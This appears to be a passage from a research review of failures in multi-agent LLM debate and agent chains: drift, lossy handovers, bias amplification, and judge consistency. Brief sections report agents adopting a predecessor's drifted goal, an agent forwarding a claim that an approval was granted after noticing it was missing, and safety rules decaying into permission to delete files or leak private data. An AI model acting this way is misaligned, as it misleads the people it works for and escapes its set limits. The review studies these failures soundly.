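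Even with a remedy, accuracy was lower after seven rounds than after one in all eight cases. The remedies added fairly little time, raising the average per debate from 7.1 seconds to 7.7 with the adviser and 8.3 with regeneration.

### When the work lasts longer

Several studies from 2026 examine systems that can't stop after one round, but they use "drift" to mean different things, including lost information, abandoned goals and weakened rules.

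A long conversation history can make a single model much less accurate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had 30 conversations of 100 turns each. Its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Accuracy did not collapse when the model received a verified summary of the current state instead of the full history.

Other measures gave little warning. The model's stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as its accuracy fell, and its coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Consistency declined, but mostly after the accuracy was lost.

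An agent that takes over from another can also continue its drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), models traded shares for a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise its profits. Recent models largely kept to this goal, even under pressure to depart from it. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour instead of returning to the goal. Testing each model only from a fresh start would miss this risk.

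### Passing work from agent to agent

In many systems, agents work in a chain and see only what the previous agent passed on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured how much this lowers performance. In one condition, a single agent played eight "lives" of a task and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each and left a 300-character note for the next. After eight lives, the chain had done about as well as the single agent had after four.

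The notes failed to carry over 19% to 48% of what a model could gain from its history, depending on the model. Neither using a stronger model nor telling the agents what to write removed the loss. Some rules of the task become visible only over several lives, so an agent that has played only one can't yet know what to record. These agents fail to accumulate knowledge, whereas agents in a drifting debate lose an answer they already have.

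Handovers can also turn an uncertain statement into a false one. In *EAIR* (2026), agents in a business workflow passed information along until one of them could email a customer. The first summary dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases. In one episode, over five steps, a missing approval came to be reported as granted, and the agent that sent the false claim had noticed earlier that the approval was missing. Of 150 episodes, 96 showed signs of drift, but in 60 of these the workflow caught the problem before it reached the customer.

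The same study shows why a repair needs more than one measure of success. These are the outcomes of 30 episodes in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Accurate email | Distorted email | No email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| No time pressure | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| A weak rule for merging information | 16 | 5 | 9 |

Both changes reduced the number of distorted emails to 5. But removing the time pressure did so partly because the agents sent fewer emails, while the merging rule increased the number of accurate ones.

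*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a handover still includes an unmet condition but no longer presents it as one the next agent must satisfy before acting. A search for missing information would not find this error, because the condition is still in the text.

Such errors may be more likely to build up when later agents cannot check them. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent interpreted a technical product report, a second wrote advertising copy and a third polished it. The meaning drifted with every report they were given. The researchers suspect this was because the later agents could not compare the text with the original.

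*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) found that inherited positions strongly influenced agents, but that agents partly corrected them when they had their own judgement of the evidence to return to. In 366 of 576 handovers, an agent received a position that differed from the one it reached from the evidence alone. It changed the position in 42% of these cases and on average moved 24% of the way back towards its own judgement. Agents running on a different model from the sender's repeated its position 53% of the time, compared with 76% for agents on the same model.

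Debating agents have a similar opportunity, because each prompt repeats the task. The agents in Becker and colleagues' experiment, for instance, could have reread the passage from *Jane Eyre*. They could not have checked the invented survey this way, because the task contained no data on school fights.

### Simulations and proposals

In a study of long-running teams, *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 business workflows and projected a success rate of 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. The simulation also determined which results counted as correct, so these figures follow from its assumptions and do not show how often real systems drift.

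Rath also proposes three remedies. Agents could periodically summarise their history, a router could send work to the more stable agents and reset the others, or prompts could include examples of the system's early behaviour. Together they reduced drift by 81.5%, but only in the simulation.

To detect drift, Rath combines twelve measures, such as the similarity of an agent's outputs over time and the rate of agreement between agents, into an index and compares them with the system's first 20 interactions. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns, so such a baseline would have included the decline. An index that rewards consistency could also give a good score to a team that consistently gives wrong answers.

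Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, discuss safety rules that weaken as agents summarise, delegate and use tools. For example, a coding agent's rule "do not delete outside auth" (the folder for login code) might later become permission to clean up irrelevant files. They propose keeping such rules in a separate, signed record and having a program check important actions against it.

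They tested part of this idea on 4,979 recorded runs of agents handling private information. Without a defence, 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of exchanges between agents leaked some of it. Filtering only the final output lowered leaks there to 2.9% but did not change leaks between agents. Checking messages and memory as well reduced leaks between agents to 3.3%. But the test replayed old runs, so the agents could not react to the missing information, and it did not cover delegation. The strictest filter stopped every leak but also removed all the information that the agents were allowed to share.

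Other proposals try to separate the kinds of drift. *Drift No More* (2026), which presents a method for teams of ten and twelve agents, measures whether agents keep to their roles, follow the current objective and have up-to-date information. FOCUS can't distinguish between these three kinds of drift.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis without experiments, describes agents that gradually adapt to one another's reading of a task until they share a reading the user never intended. Each agent may reason correctly from what it has been told. It also notes that tests of conformity measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer, but not how hard the agent is to correct afterwards. Becker and colleagues' recovery rates partly address this, though their agents had to correct themselves without new evidence.

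Measurements from systems in everyday use are harder to find. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent, whose rate of critical failures varied by about four percentage points over the observation period. After twelve weeks without a new evaluation, the standard deviation of the forecast failure rate would be 2.9 points, too large to tell whether the agent was at its best or its worst. This kind of drift can come from a change in the underlying model or in the people the agent deals with, and it can occur without a long conversation.

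*Emergence World* (2026) introduces a platform for running groups of agents over weeks or months. It raises the question of whether a group's behaviour in its first hours or days predicts where it will end up. Seven-round debates can't answer that question.

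## How weak individual leanings become a strong collective bias

A group can agree almost unanimously on a preference that its members barely show on their own. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Okawa, who varied how random the agents' choices were. With little randomness, groups settled on a biased answer within one or two rounds.

### Investments and verdicts at different temperatures

Okawa used Du and colleagues' procedure and ran the debates for seven rounds. In one task, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed how to invest $10,000 in five assets and explained the choice in a sentence or two. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money that went into US assets. In the other task, six copies of GPT-3.5 or six copies of GPT-4 judged whether an answer written by GPT-3.5 or one written by GPT-4 was better. These agents exchanged only their verdicts, and bias meant a model's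 preference for its own answers.

At a temperature of 0.1, first-round leanings quickly became a biased consensus. Groups at 0.8 and 1.4 resisted those leanings better. Bias rose steeply as the temperature fell, and below about 0.5, investment returns were also lower and verdicts agreed less often with human ones.

Voting can't explain the increase, because Okawa averaged the agents' final choices instead of taking a majority. But a low temperature also strengthens a leaning in an agent working alone. An agent that picks one of two options 55% of the time at temperature 1 picks it 88% of the time at temperature 0.1. Comparing final results across temperatures therefore mixes the effect of the debate with an effect on each agent. Bias also grew after the first round at a single temperature, which is better evidence that the debate mattered, although the experiment had no control in which agents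 revised their answers without seeing their peers' answers.

The measures of bias also have weaknesses. US companies make up well over half of the world index that Okawa used as a benchmark, so even a neutral portfolio would be mostly American. The returns cover only about five weeks, which Okawa acknowledges is short. GPT-4 may prefer its own answers to GPT-3.5's because they are better. GPT-3.5's growing preference for its own answers is harder to justify, so it is the most convincing of these results.

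### An equation for the average opinion

To explain the pattern, Okawa adapted a model from physics that describes how the atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours. Each agent chooses between two options, which count as +1 and −1. Its choice depends on its own leaning, the choices of the others and chance. In a very large group of identical agents that all see one another, the average opinion follows

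$$m(t+1)=\tanh\big[b\,(J\,m(t)+h)\big].$$

Here $m(t)$ is the average of all the choices in round $t$. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone has chosen +1. $h$ is an agent's own leaning, and $J$ is the strength of the pull towards the others' average opinion. The larger $b$ is, the less chance affects the choice, and Okawa sets it to 1 divided by the temperature. The function tanh hardly changes small numbers but levels off at 1 and −1, so the average stays between those values.

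Suppose that $b=1$ and $h=0.05$. An agent that ignored its peers would choose the favoured option 52.5% of the time. Starting from an even split, $m=0$, the equation gives:

| Step | Strong pull, $J=2$ | Weak pull, $J=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Final level | 0.96 | 0.10 |

With the same individual leaning, 98% of the agents end up choosing the favoured option when the pull is strong, but only 55% do when it is weak.

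While $m$ is small, tanh makes almost no difference and the equation is close to

$$m(t+1)\approx bJ\,m(t)+bh.$$

Each round multiplies the average by $bJ$ and adds a little more of the agents' own leaning. If $bJ$ is less than 1, the increases shrink and the average settles near $bh/(1-bJ)$, which is 0.1 in the example. If $bJ$ is greater than 1, the increases grow until the group is nearly unanimous. Halving the temperature doubles $b$, which can push a group over this threshold even if its members become no more biased or conformist.

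In Okawa's version for debates, $J$ is the pull of one peer multiplied by the number of peers an agent sees. If each peer has a pull of 0.2, $J$ is 2 for an agent that sees ten peers and 0.6 for one that sees three. At temperature 1, the first value is above the threshold and the second is below it. In the experiments, showing agents fewer peers did weaken the shared preference.

This prediction conflicts with the martingale model of Choi and colleagues, in which discussion leaves the average belief unchanged. The two models differ in how strongly agents respond to a small majority. When $bJ=2$ and agents have no leaning of their own, a group with 55% in favour of an option moves to 60% in the next round. Hao and colleagues' agents also seem to have responded more than proportionally to majorities, since an agent with the right answer nearly always gave in after reading the reasoning of four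 peers who disagreed, although those peers made up only 80% of the group.

### Where the equation fits and where it doesn't

Okawa tested the equation on two simpler tasks with groups of eleven agents. In one, the agents chose between the letters O and I, and in the other, they decided whether Jane or John should get a task, using scenarios from Borah and Mihalcea. Okawa could strengthen an agent's leaning by adding to the score of one option. At low temperatures, even a weak leaning led to near unanimity, as the equation predicts.

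The main charts for these tests don't show which option a group chose. A unanimous group gets the highest score whether it chooses O or I. If groups chose each option equally often, they would show strong conformity but no consistent bias. Small groups also score above zero by chance, and eleven agents tossing fair coins would average 0.25. The investment and judging tasks avoid this problem because their measures show the direction of a group's choice.

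Okawa's estimates of each model's leaning and conformity raise a more serious difficulty. DeepSeek V3, which had the strongest conformity, and the Llama models, which had clear conformity but little gender bias of their own, fit the explanation well. But the estimates of conformity for the GPT models were negative, meaning that agents tended to move away from the majority. With $b=1$, $h=0.05$ and $J=-0.5$, the average settles at 0.033, below the 0.05 that the agents would show alone. Conformity therefore can't explain why groups of GPT-4.1 Nano became nearly unanimous in the simple tasks, though the effect of a low temperature on each separate agent might.

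### Small groups and mixed groups

The equation's sharp threshold appears only in very large groups, where chance averages out. Suppose again that each agent chooses the favoured option 52.5% of the time before seeing the others. In a group of eleven, the first majority will favour the other option about 43% of the time, and conformity will then work against the agents' own leaning. In a group of 1,001, this happens only about 6% of the time. Chance also affects small groups in later rounds. Averaged over many small groups, the shared preference therefore rises gradually as conformity increases or the temperature falls.

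Mixing models reduced the collective bias. Okawa formed groups of three from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 at temperature 1.2, and tried different amounts of added bias. The final average opinion ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when all three agents ran on the same model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. The equation predicted the mixed groups' results well from the behaviour of the unmixed groups.

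In a mixed group, leanings in opposite directions partly cancel, and agents that respond less to their peers hold back the rest. Cancellation would bring the average closer to zero even if the agents never communicated, so the narrower range doesn't show how much mixing changed the discussion. Mixing would help less if all the models leaned the same way, as they might after training on similar text.

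Okawa also mixed temperatures while keeping the same model. In the investment and judging tasks, groups with temperatures spread between 1.3 and 1.7 showed less bias and performed better than groups with a single temperature.

### A game in which the only goal is to match

Okawa's equation treats an agent's leaning as fixed, but experiments with a naming game suggest that it can depend on the agent's history. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could see the results of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

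With each of the four models tested, the whole population settled on a single letter, and some letters won much more often than others. But individual agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no statistically significant preference among the letters on their first move. They could still have had a small preference, which according to Okawa's equation may be enough to produce the collective bias.

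A version with only two letters revealed another source of bias. In one example, agents chose Q and M about equally often in their first two games. In the third, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout that history, the agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen it 84.8% of the time. The preference was already part of how a single agent responded to its history, so a test with no history could not detect it, but interaction produced the histories that revealed it.

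### Preferences that grow, appear or reverse

The same first author, now publishing as Flint, examined this effect on a larger scale with Aiello and other colleagues in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). Their agents chose between two words, such as "her" and "his". An agent that remembers up to five games can have 1,365 different histories. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, which let them simulate very large populations by drawing from these probabilities instead of running the language model for every move.

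The experiments tested eleven pairs of words on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. In populations of 24 agents, interaction strengthened, created or reversed preferences. Llama and GPT-4o populations strengthened an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American". They developed a preference for "African" over "White" where individual agents had none, and they usually settled on "gay" although individual agents preferred "straight".

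A made-up example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose that 55% of agents choose A in their first game. Agents that match their partner repeat the word, but after a mismatch they choose B 80% of the time. Both partners choose A in 30.25% of the first games, both choose B in 20.25%, and 49.5% are mismatches. In the next game, the share choosing A is

$$0.3025+0.495\times0.2\approx0.40.$$

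B now leads by 60% to 40%, and later games can reinforce its lead. An agent's first choice gives no warning of this.

Okawa's equation can't produce such a result. In it, an evenly split population moves in the direction its agents lean, and if they have no leaning, nothing consistently moves a large population away from an even split. Flint and colleagues found the same limit in the standard mathematical version of the naming game, which explains only how a preference gets stronger.

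A preference in one model does not predict the outcome in another. When the options were "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same tendencies, but Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

Group size had a large effect. These are the shares of simulated GPT-4o populations that settled on "African" rather than "White", among those that reached agreement:

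| Number of agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches can decide which word a small population adopts, but in a large population these chance effects average out and the agents' usual responses determine the result. Flint and colleagues confirmed this with equations for an infinitely large population. For some word pairs, only agreement on the favoured word was stable. For others, agreement on either word could last, but a large population that started with no history always moved towards the same one.

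The population size at which chance stopped affecting the result varied widely. For "short" and "tall", two Llama agents were enough to give the same result every time. For "Black" and "White" in Qwen, chance still affected the result in populations of about 10,000. Llama's preference for "straight" reversed only in groups of six or more, so a test with three agents would have missed the change. Even large Llama populations could remain divided over "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

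"Bias" has a narrow meaning in this work. A population that settles on "gay" has chosen a word to score points in a game, without making a judgement about gay people. Flint and colleagues selected words with social associations but make no claim about which outcome would be fair.

### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute the earlier finding that the agents developed shared conventions spontaneously. They argue that once a word has matched, a rule in the simulation narrows the agent's options to that word, which makes repeated matches likely. They also argue that the models may have learned such games from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled a known theory, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating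 a successful choice as a good strategy. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

A model that recognises a game when asked about it may not rely on that knowledge while playing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, add that, from each model's perspective, there was one opponent rather than a population. If pairs had stuck rigidly to their first successful word, the population would not have agreed, because different pairs would have started with different words.

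The stronger reply on collective bias to Barrie and Törnberg's objection is that an agent can't use the fact that players converge to predict which word they will converge on. That fact also doesn't explain why "her" wins with one model and "his" with another. Training data could still explain why the agents respond differently to similar histories. The objection therefore weakens the claim that conventions emerge spontaneously more than it weakens the claim that interaction changes which convention wins.

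### Judges that debate their verdicts

If interaction generally strengthens small leanings, it should also do so in tasks that language models perform in practice. *Judging with Many Minds* tests this for models that choose the better of two answers. In the debates, a critic whose prompt encourages disagreement reads the judge's verdict and gives its own, and the judge may then revise. In the alternative setup, a model called a meta-judge reads verdicts that several judges reached separately and gives a final one.

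The study changes the prompt in ways that should not affect the verdict and counts how often it stays the same. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on 480 pairs of answers. It played both roles in the debate, and as meta-judge it read the verdicts of four different models:

| Change to the prompt | Single judge | Debate, first exchange | Debate, third exchange | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
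| Swapping the order of the answers | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 81.9% |
| Padding one answer | 71.6% | 63.7% | 59.8% | 76.2% |
| Adding that most people prefer one answer | 74.6% | 66.7% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Asking the judge to reason first | 83.5% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 83.7% |

Consistency fell after the first exchange in all nine combinations of judge and critic, and changed much less after that. Across all the settings, meta-judges' consistency was typically within 2% of a single judge's, so the gains in the table are better than usual. Meta-judges probably resist the drop partly because the judges reach their verdicts before they can influence one another.

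The study interprets lower consistency as greater bias, but lower consistency could also mean that verdicts became less stable. A judge that chose by tossing a coin would change its verdict half the time without favouring any position or length. A critic told to disagree could easily add this kind of randomness, and consistency fell by similar amounts for all four changes, which fits this explanation. Repeating each debate with an unchanged prompt would show how much of the fall is due to chance. Counting how often padding moved the verdict towards the longer answer would directly test for a preference for length.

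A critic can also make the judge more reliable. In one test, the critic used a method that keeps answer order from affecting its verdict. GPT-4o-mini then gave the same verdict in both orders 81.7% of the time after the first exchange and 83.1% after the third, compared with 79.3% on its own. Adding the same agent to the meta-judge's pool made little difference.

### Stereotypes in groups with assigned identities

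*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of four agents for social stereotypes. The questions do not give enough information to choose between two people or groups, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Some agents had to represent a social group. For a question about an old and a young person, for example, agents might speak for old people and young people.

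For GPT-4.1-mini, these are the shares of cases on one of the three tests that ended without a stereotyped answer:

| Agents' roles | Single agent | Cooperation | Debate | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups in the question | 86.4% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 26.7% |
| Other social groups | 91.7% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 71.8% |
| No group | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |

A conversation counts as free of stereotypes only if all four agents avoid them in their final answers. If the single-agent column counts one answer per question, this rule puts groups of agents at a disadvantage. Four independent agents that each avoid a stereotype 86.4% of the time would all do so in only $0.864^4\approx55.7\%$ of cases. The real figure would be higher because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, the scoring rule could explain the small declines under cooperation and debate. The fall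 to 26.7% under competition is too large for the scoring rule alone to explain. In that condition, the prompts asked agents to compete on behalf of the social groups in the question, which gave them a reason to accuse the other group.

Without assigned identities, cooperation and debate made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse under both. In all three models whose rounds Nguyen and colleagues analysed, stereotypes appeared and spread most in the first round of communication.

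Comparing groups of equal size avoids the scoring problem. Nguyen and colleagues had five agents cooperate, either with every agent seeing all the others or with messages passing along a chain. GPT-4o-mini groups avoided stereotypes in 81.8% of cases in the first setup and 86.9% in the chain. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 70.7% and 83.9%. This agrees with Okawa's finding that agents are less likely to share a bias when they see fewer peers.

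### Credit and income decisions

Results in finance go in both directions. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, combined three different models in each group and asked them to estimate people's incomes or credit risk. One measure of bias was the difference in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. These are three examples from the income task, in percentage points:

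| Models | Gap for each model alone | Gap after discussion, in two designs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The gap became larger than any member's in the first group and smaller than any member's in the second. But the income test included only 488 people, so each gap has a standard error of about three or four points. Testing every system on the same people removes some of this uncertainty from the comparisons, but the differences are still small.

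Across all the groups, the accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit. In the most extreme 1% of comparisons, it more than doubled, or grew about tenfold on another measure. Such ratios can exaggerate the harm, because a tenfold increase could be a rise from only 0.2 to 2 percentage points.

Madigan and colleagues also told single models not to give reasons, while debating agents had to explain their decisions. Some of the change may therefore come from reasoning rather than debate, so a single model that explained its answers would be a better baseline. The results still support testing the group as a whole, because its members' scores did not predict whether the gap would grow or shrink.

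### Choices with and without reasons

Most of the evidence for strong amplification comes from situations unlike an ordinary debate. In the naming game, agents earn points by matching, so following a common choice is sensible. In Okawa's simple tasks, agents see a list of answers with no arguments and must choose one of two options, so an agent with no other information has little reason to resist the majority.

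In a debate about a factual question, agents may also lean towards the right answer. Okawa's full model includes this leaning alongside the bias. If the leaning towards the right answer is 0.10 and the bias towards the wrong one is 0.05, the net leaning is 0.05 towards the right answer, and the same strong conformity would then spread that answer through the group.

Arguments could strengthen either tendency. Flint and colleagues had agents in a version of the naming game give short reasons for their choices. Interaction still created biases that individual agents did not have, and these biases grew with the size of the group. Further testing is needed to learn whether giving reasons also allows a preference to reverse. The agents were still trying to match each other, so their reasons did not have to address whether an answer was true.

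Strategy games are closer to a debate because some moves are better than others. *When Debate Fails* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues) found that debates between copies of one model reinforced its biases in such games instead of correcting them. A later version, *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), attributes this to the model's initial belief and to the agents' tendency to be persuaded by arguments because they are already popular. These two causes correspond roughly to $h$ and $J$ in Okawa's equation. The proposed remedy has the model work out the principles of the game before debating, then gives the agents different viewpoints. It improved their decisions, which suggests that a better starting belief and more varied agents can help even when every agent runs on the same model.

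## Why group-level biases have been studied less, and how common they are

In a 2025 review, Tillmann wrote that group-level biases had generally been neglected, with degeneration-of-thought and problem drift as the exceptions. But in 2024, Borah and Mihalcea had already found that gender stereotypes grow when agents interact, and Flint Ashery and colleagues had reported collective bias in the naming game. Tillmann may still be right that researchers have studied single models far more, but the review is weak evidence for this. Motger and colleagues criticise it for lacking a clear protocol, relying entirely on an AI-assisted tool and not reporting exactly how many studies it includes.

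### What a review of 141 studies leaves out

Motger and colleagues' own review, which covers debate research up to July 2025, is a better test. Its four research questions are about what people use debate for, how they design the participants, how they structure the interaction and how the agents reach agreement, but none is about how debates fail.

In their results, Motger and colleagues mention failures only in passing. They note that agents with the same persona are prone to "premature convergence and shared errors", that early speakers can anchor later ones, and that filtering messages can reduce echo-chamber effects. They end with a list of eight research gaps, including memory, cost and the pattern of links between agents. Only one, the order in which agents speak, concerns a source of bias. Among their examples of how debate is used, six studies try to reduce bias or harmful content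 in models' output, and two examine conformity within a group.

These lists give only examples, and a review's questions reflect the reviewers' interests. Motger and colleagues also searched for the phrase "multi-agent debate" or its abbreviation and then followed citations, so work on naming games was unlikely to be included. The search ended before Wynn and colleagues published and before most of the experiments that compare debate with solitary revision. The review is therefore good evidence that failure was a side topic in debate research up to mid-2025, but not that it still is.

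Later writers still describe a gap. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen and colleagues write that earlier work on bias dealt mainly with individual models, and that studies of groups usually scored the final output and illustrated the rest with sample conversations. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, call the spread of bias through multi-agent systems "mostly unexplored". In an August 2026 article about Flint and colleagues' study, Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London, writes that safety tests almost always describe one agent responding alone, and that tests of groups use a single fixed size. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, say that the alignment of groups "remains ripe for exploration", but the only work they cite for this dates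 from 2019.

Each of these statements introduces or promotes a study that fills the gap it describes, so the writers had a reason to make the gap look large. The claim of neglect is plausible, but none of the statements compares the number of studies on single models with the number on groups. Wu and colleagues' references give a rough idea of the difference, because they include surveys of bias and fairness in language models from 2023 and 2024, when research on debate had barely begun.

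### Explanations with and without evidence

The simplest explanation for why group-level biases have been studied less is that researchers had tests for single models before there were any debating groups to study. Debate between models dates from 2023. Nguyen and colleagues tested their groups for stereotypes with three sets of questions that other researchers had published between 2020 and 2022 to test language models.

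Those older tests may also have influenced what researchers looked for. A test of a single model can't measure the effects of group size or peer influence, so it could not have revealed the reversed preferences in the naming game, for example. The dates are facts, but the idea that researchers studied groups less because they inherited these methods is an inference.

There is also good evidence that researchers approached debate as a remedy. Liang and colleagues proposed it to fix a failure of single models, and Motger and colleagues found that people in medicine, software and security mainly use it as a "reliability layer", to reduce errors or expose weaknesses. Someone who adds a debate to make a diagnosis more reliable will measure whether accuracy rises and, if it does, will have little reason to look for cases the debate made worse. This last point is again an inference, since none of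 these studies involved asking researchers how they chose their topics.

The usual measures make such cases easy to miss because a final score can hide gains and losses that cancel out, as it did in the GLM-4.6 debates. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *M3MAD-Bench* that existing benchmarks for groups of agents rely mostly on accuracy and the amount of text processed. Their benchmark adds only the time taken.

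Tests of single models score final answers too, so scoring alone can't explain why group-level biases have been studied less. Testing for group-level biases also requires a comparison run without discussion, which many studies lack.

The cost of reading transcripts was probably a bigger obstacle in 2023 than it is now. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used language models to label more than 3,000 failed debates. They estimated that the labelling and related analysis cost roughly $13 to $25, and the whole project $38 to $50, not counting their university's own computers. Reading by hand is still slow. Li and colleagues labelled 100 cases for *M3MAD-Bench*, and Becker's team had experts read 170 excerpts. Labelling by language models isn't always reliable, either. When Pitre and colleagues gave models whole transcripts and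 asked for labels directly, the results were uneven and especially weak for specific errors.

Other explanations fit less well. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen design choices behind every debate. If each choice had only two options, there would be $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible designs, and the choice of design can affect scores greatly. Li and colleagues ran the two founding designs, one by Du and colleagues and one by Liang and colleagues, on the same seven text-only tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues' design averaged 53.9%, Liang and colleagues' averaged 38.2%, and a single answer averaged 51.0%. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were 67.0%, 63.6% and 65.3%, respectively.

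Debates between models can be designed in many ways, so a failure rate from one design may not apply to another. The same problem affects studies of debate's benefits, but researchers have published plenty of those. The number of design choices helps explain why findings are hard to combine, but it is a weaker explanation for why there are few findings on group-level failures.

The gap may look larger than it is because the terms are unsettled. Writers use "groupthink", "premature consensus" and "collective delusion" for overlapping failures, so a search for one term will miss papers that use another. Even "multi-agent debate" is a poor search term. When Motger and colleagues searched a database for it, they got 29 papers and kept 11. They found 118 of their 141 studies by looking at later papers that cited the ones they already had. They had kept the search narrow on purpose, because broader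 words such as "discussion" brought in too many irrelevant papers. Studies of group-level bias would be even harder to find, so a count of them would probably be too low.

### Three catalogues of failed debates

Pitre and colleagues' study is the largest of three attempts to classify what goes wrong. They ran groups of typically three, five or seven agents on eight sets of questions and programming tasks, and most debates could last up to five rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They kept the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round, because they wanted failures that the interaction could have caused.

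GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarised each transcript and suggested descriptions of the errors, which Pitre and colleagues then sorted into a fixed list with the help of other programs. One debate could receive several labels. These are five of the specific ones:

| Label | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |
| Premature consensus | 1,913 | 59.6% |
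| Failure of the moderator or hierarchy | 1,379 | 42.9% |
| Repeated switching between answers | 834 | 26.0% |
| Answer drift | 790 | 24.6% |

Premature consensus here means that the agents agreed too early or followed the majority without checking the answer independently. Answer drift means that the answer changed without a clear reason in the evidence. Unlike problem drift, it doesn't require the answer to get worse, so it includes cases where a group moves from one wrong answer to another.

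Three people read each of 200 randomly chosen failed debates, and the automatic labels matched their agreed labels fairly well, with a score of 0.84 for specific labels, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the readers' task was to describe what had gone wrong, so they too knew that the group had failed.

Some types of failure appear in a high share of failed debates almost by definition. Pitre and colleagues found "recovery failures" in 94.9% of the failed debates, but this category includes any group that missed an error, did not repair it, or abandoned the better answer. Nearly every group that ends up wrong has done at least one of these.

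Premature consensus in failed debates is more informative if it is rarer in successful ones. On the six non-programming tests, Pitre and colleagues found it in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. However, their prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure, while their prompt for successful ones did not reveal the outcome and allowed the model to report no errors.

In a fairer comparison from the same study, Pitre and colleagues took 304 debates, pairing one that ended in a right answer with one that ended in a wrong answer on each question, and had a model label them without showing it the outcomes. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates (44%), about as often in the right ones as in the wrong ones. This comparison used a more explicit definition and included programming questions, so it differs somewhat from the earlier one. Still, the result suggests that early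 agreement is common in debates generally, and that readers see it as the cause of a failure mainly when they know the group was wrong.

The change in each group's majority is a more direct measure of harm. These are the shares of all debates on the six tests:

| | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| First majority wrong | 20.7% | 40.6% |

Only about one in twelve failures began with a right majority. Keeping the first majority's answer would have prevented those failures, but it would also have prevented nearly six times as many corrections. The number of corrections may be overstated, because in 46.3% of debates at least one agent at some point gave no answer, and a group with few usable first answers could easily improve. The balance also depends on the task. On ethics questions, 12.3% of debates went from right to wrong and only 3.3% from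 wrong to right.

In 13.5% of all debates, a minority of agents began with the right answer but the group ended up wrong. The group lost correct information in these debates, but a majority vote without discussion would also have overruled the minority. The share rises with group size, from 11.4% with three agents to 17.7% with seven.

Li and colleagues assigned each of their 100 randomly chosen failures to a single category by hand. They classed 65 as "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, the right answer appeared during the debate but the final step failed to select it. In the remaining 18, either an agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus, or repetition and formatting problems made the discussion worse.

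A group can meet the definition of collective delusion even if its agents would have done no better alone. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, groups often united behind a wrong majority's answer even when their members didn't communicate. A reader of transcripts can see that agents praised each other's errors, but can't tell whether the praise changed anything.

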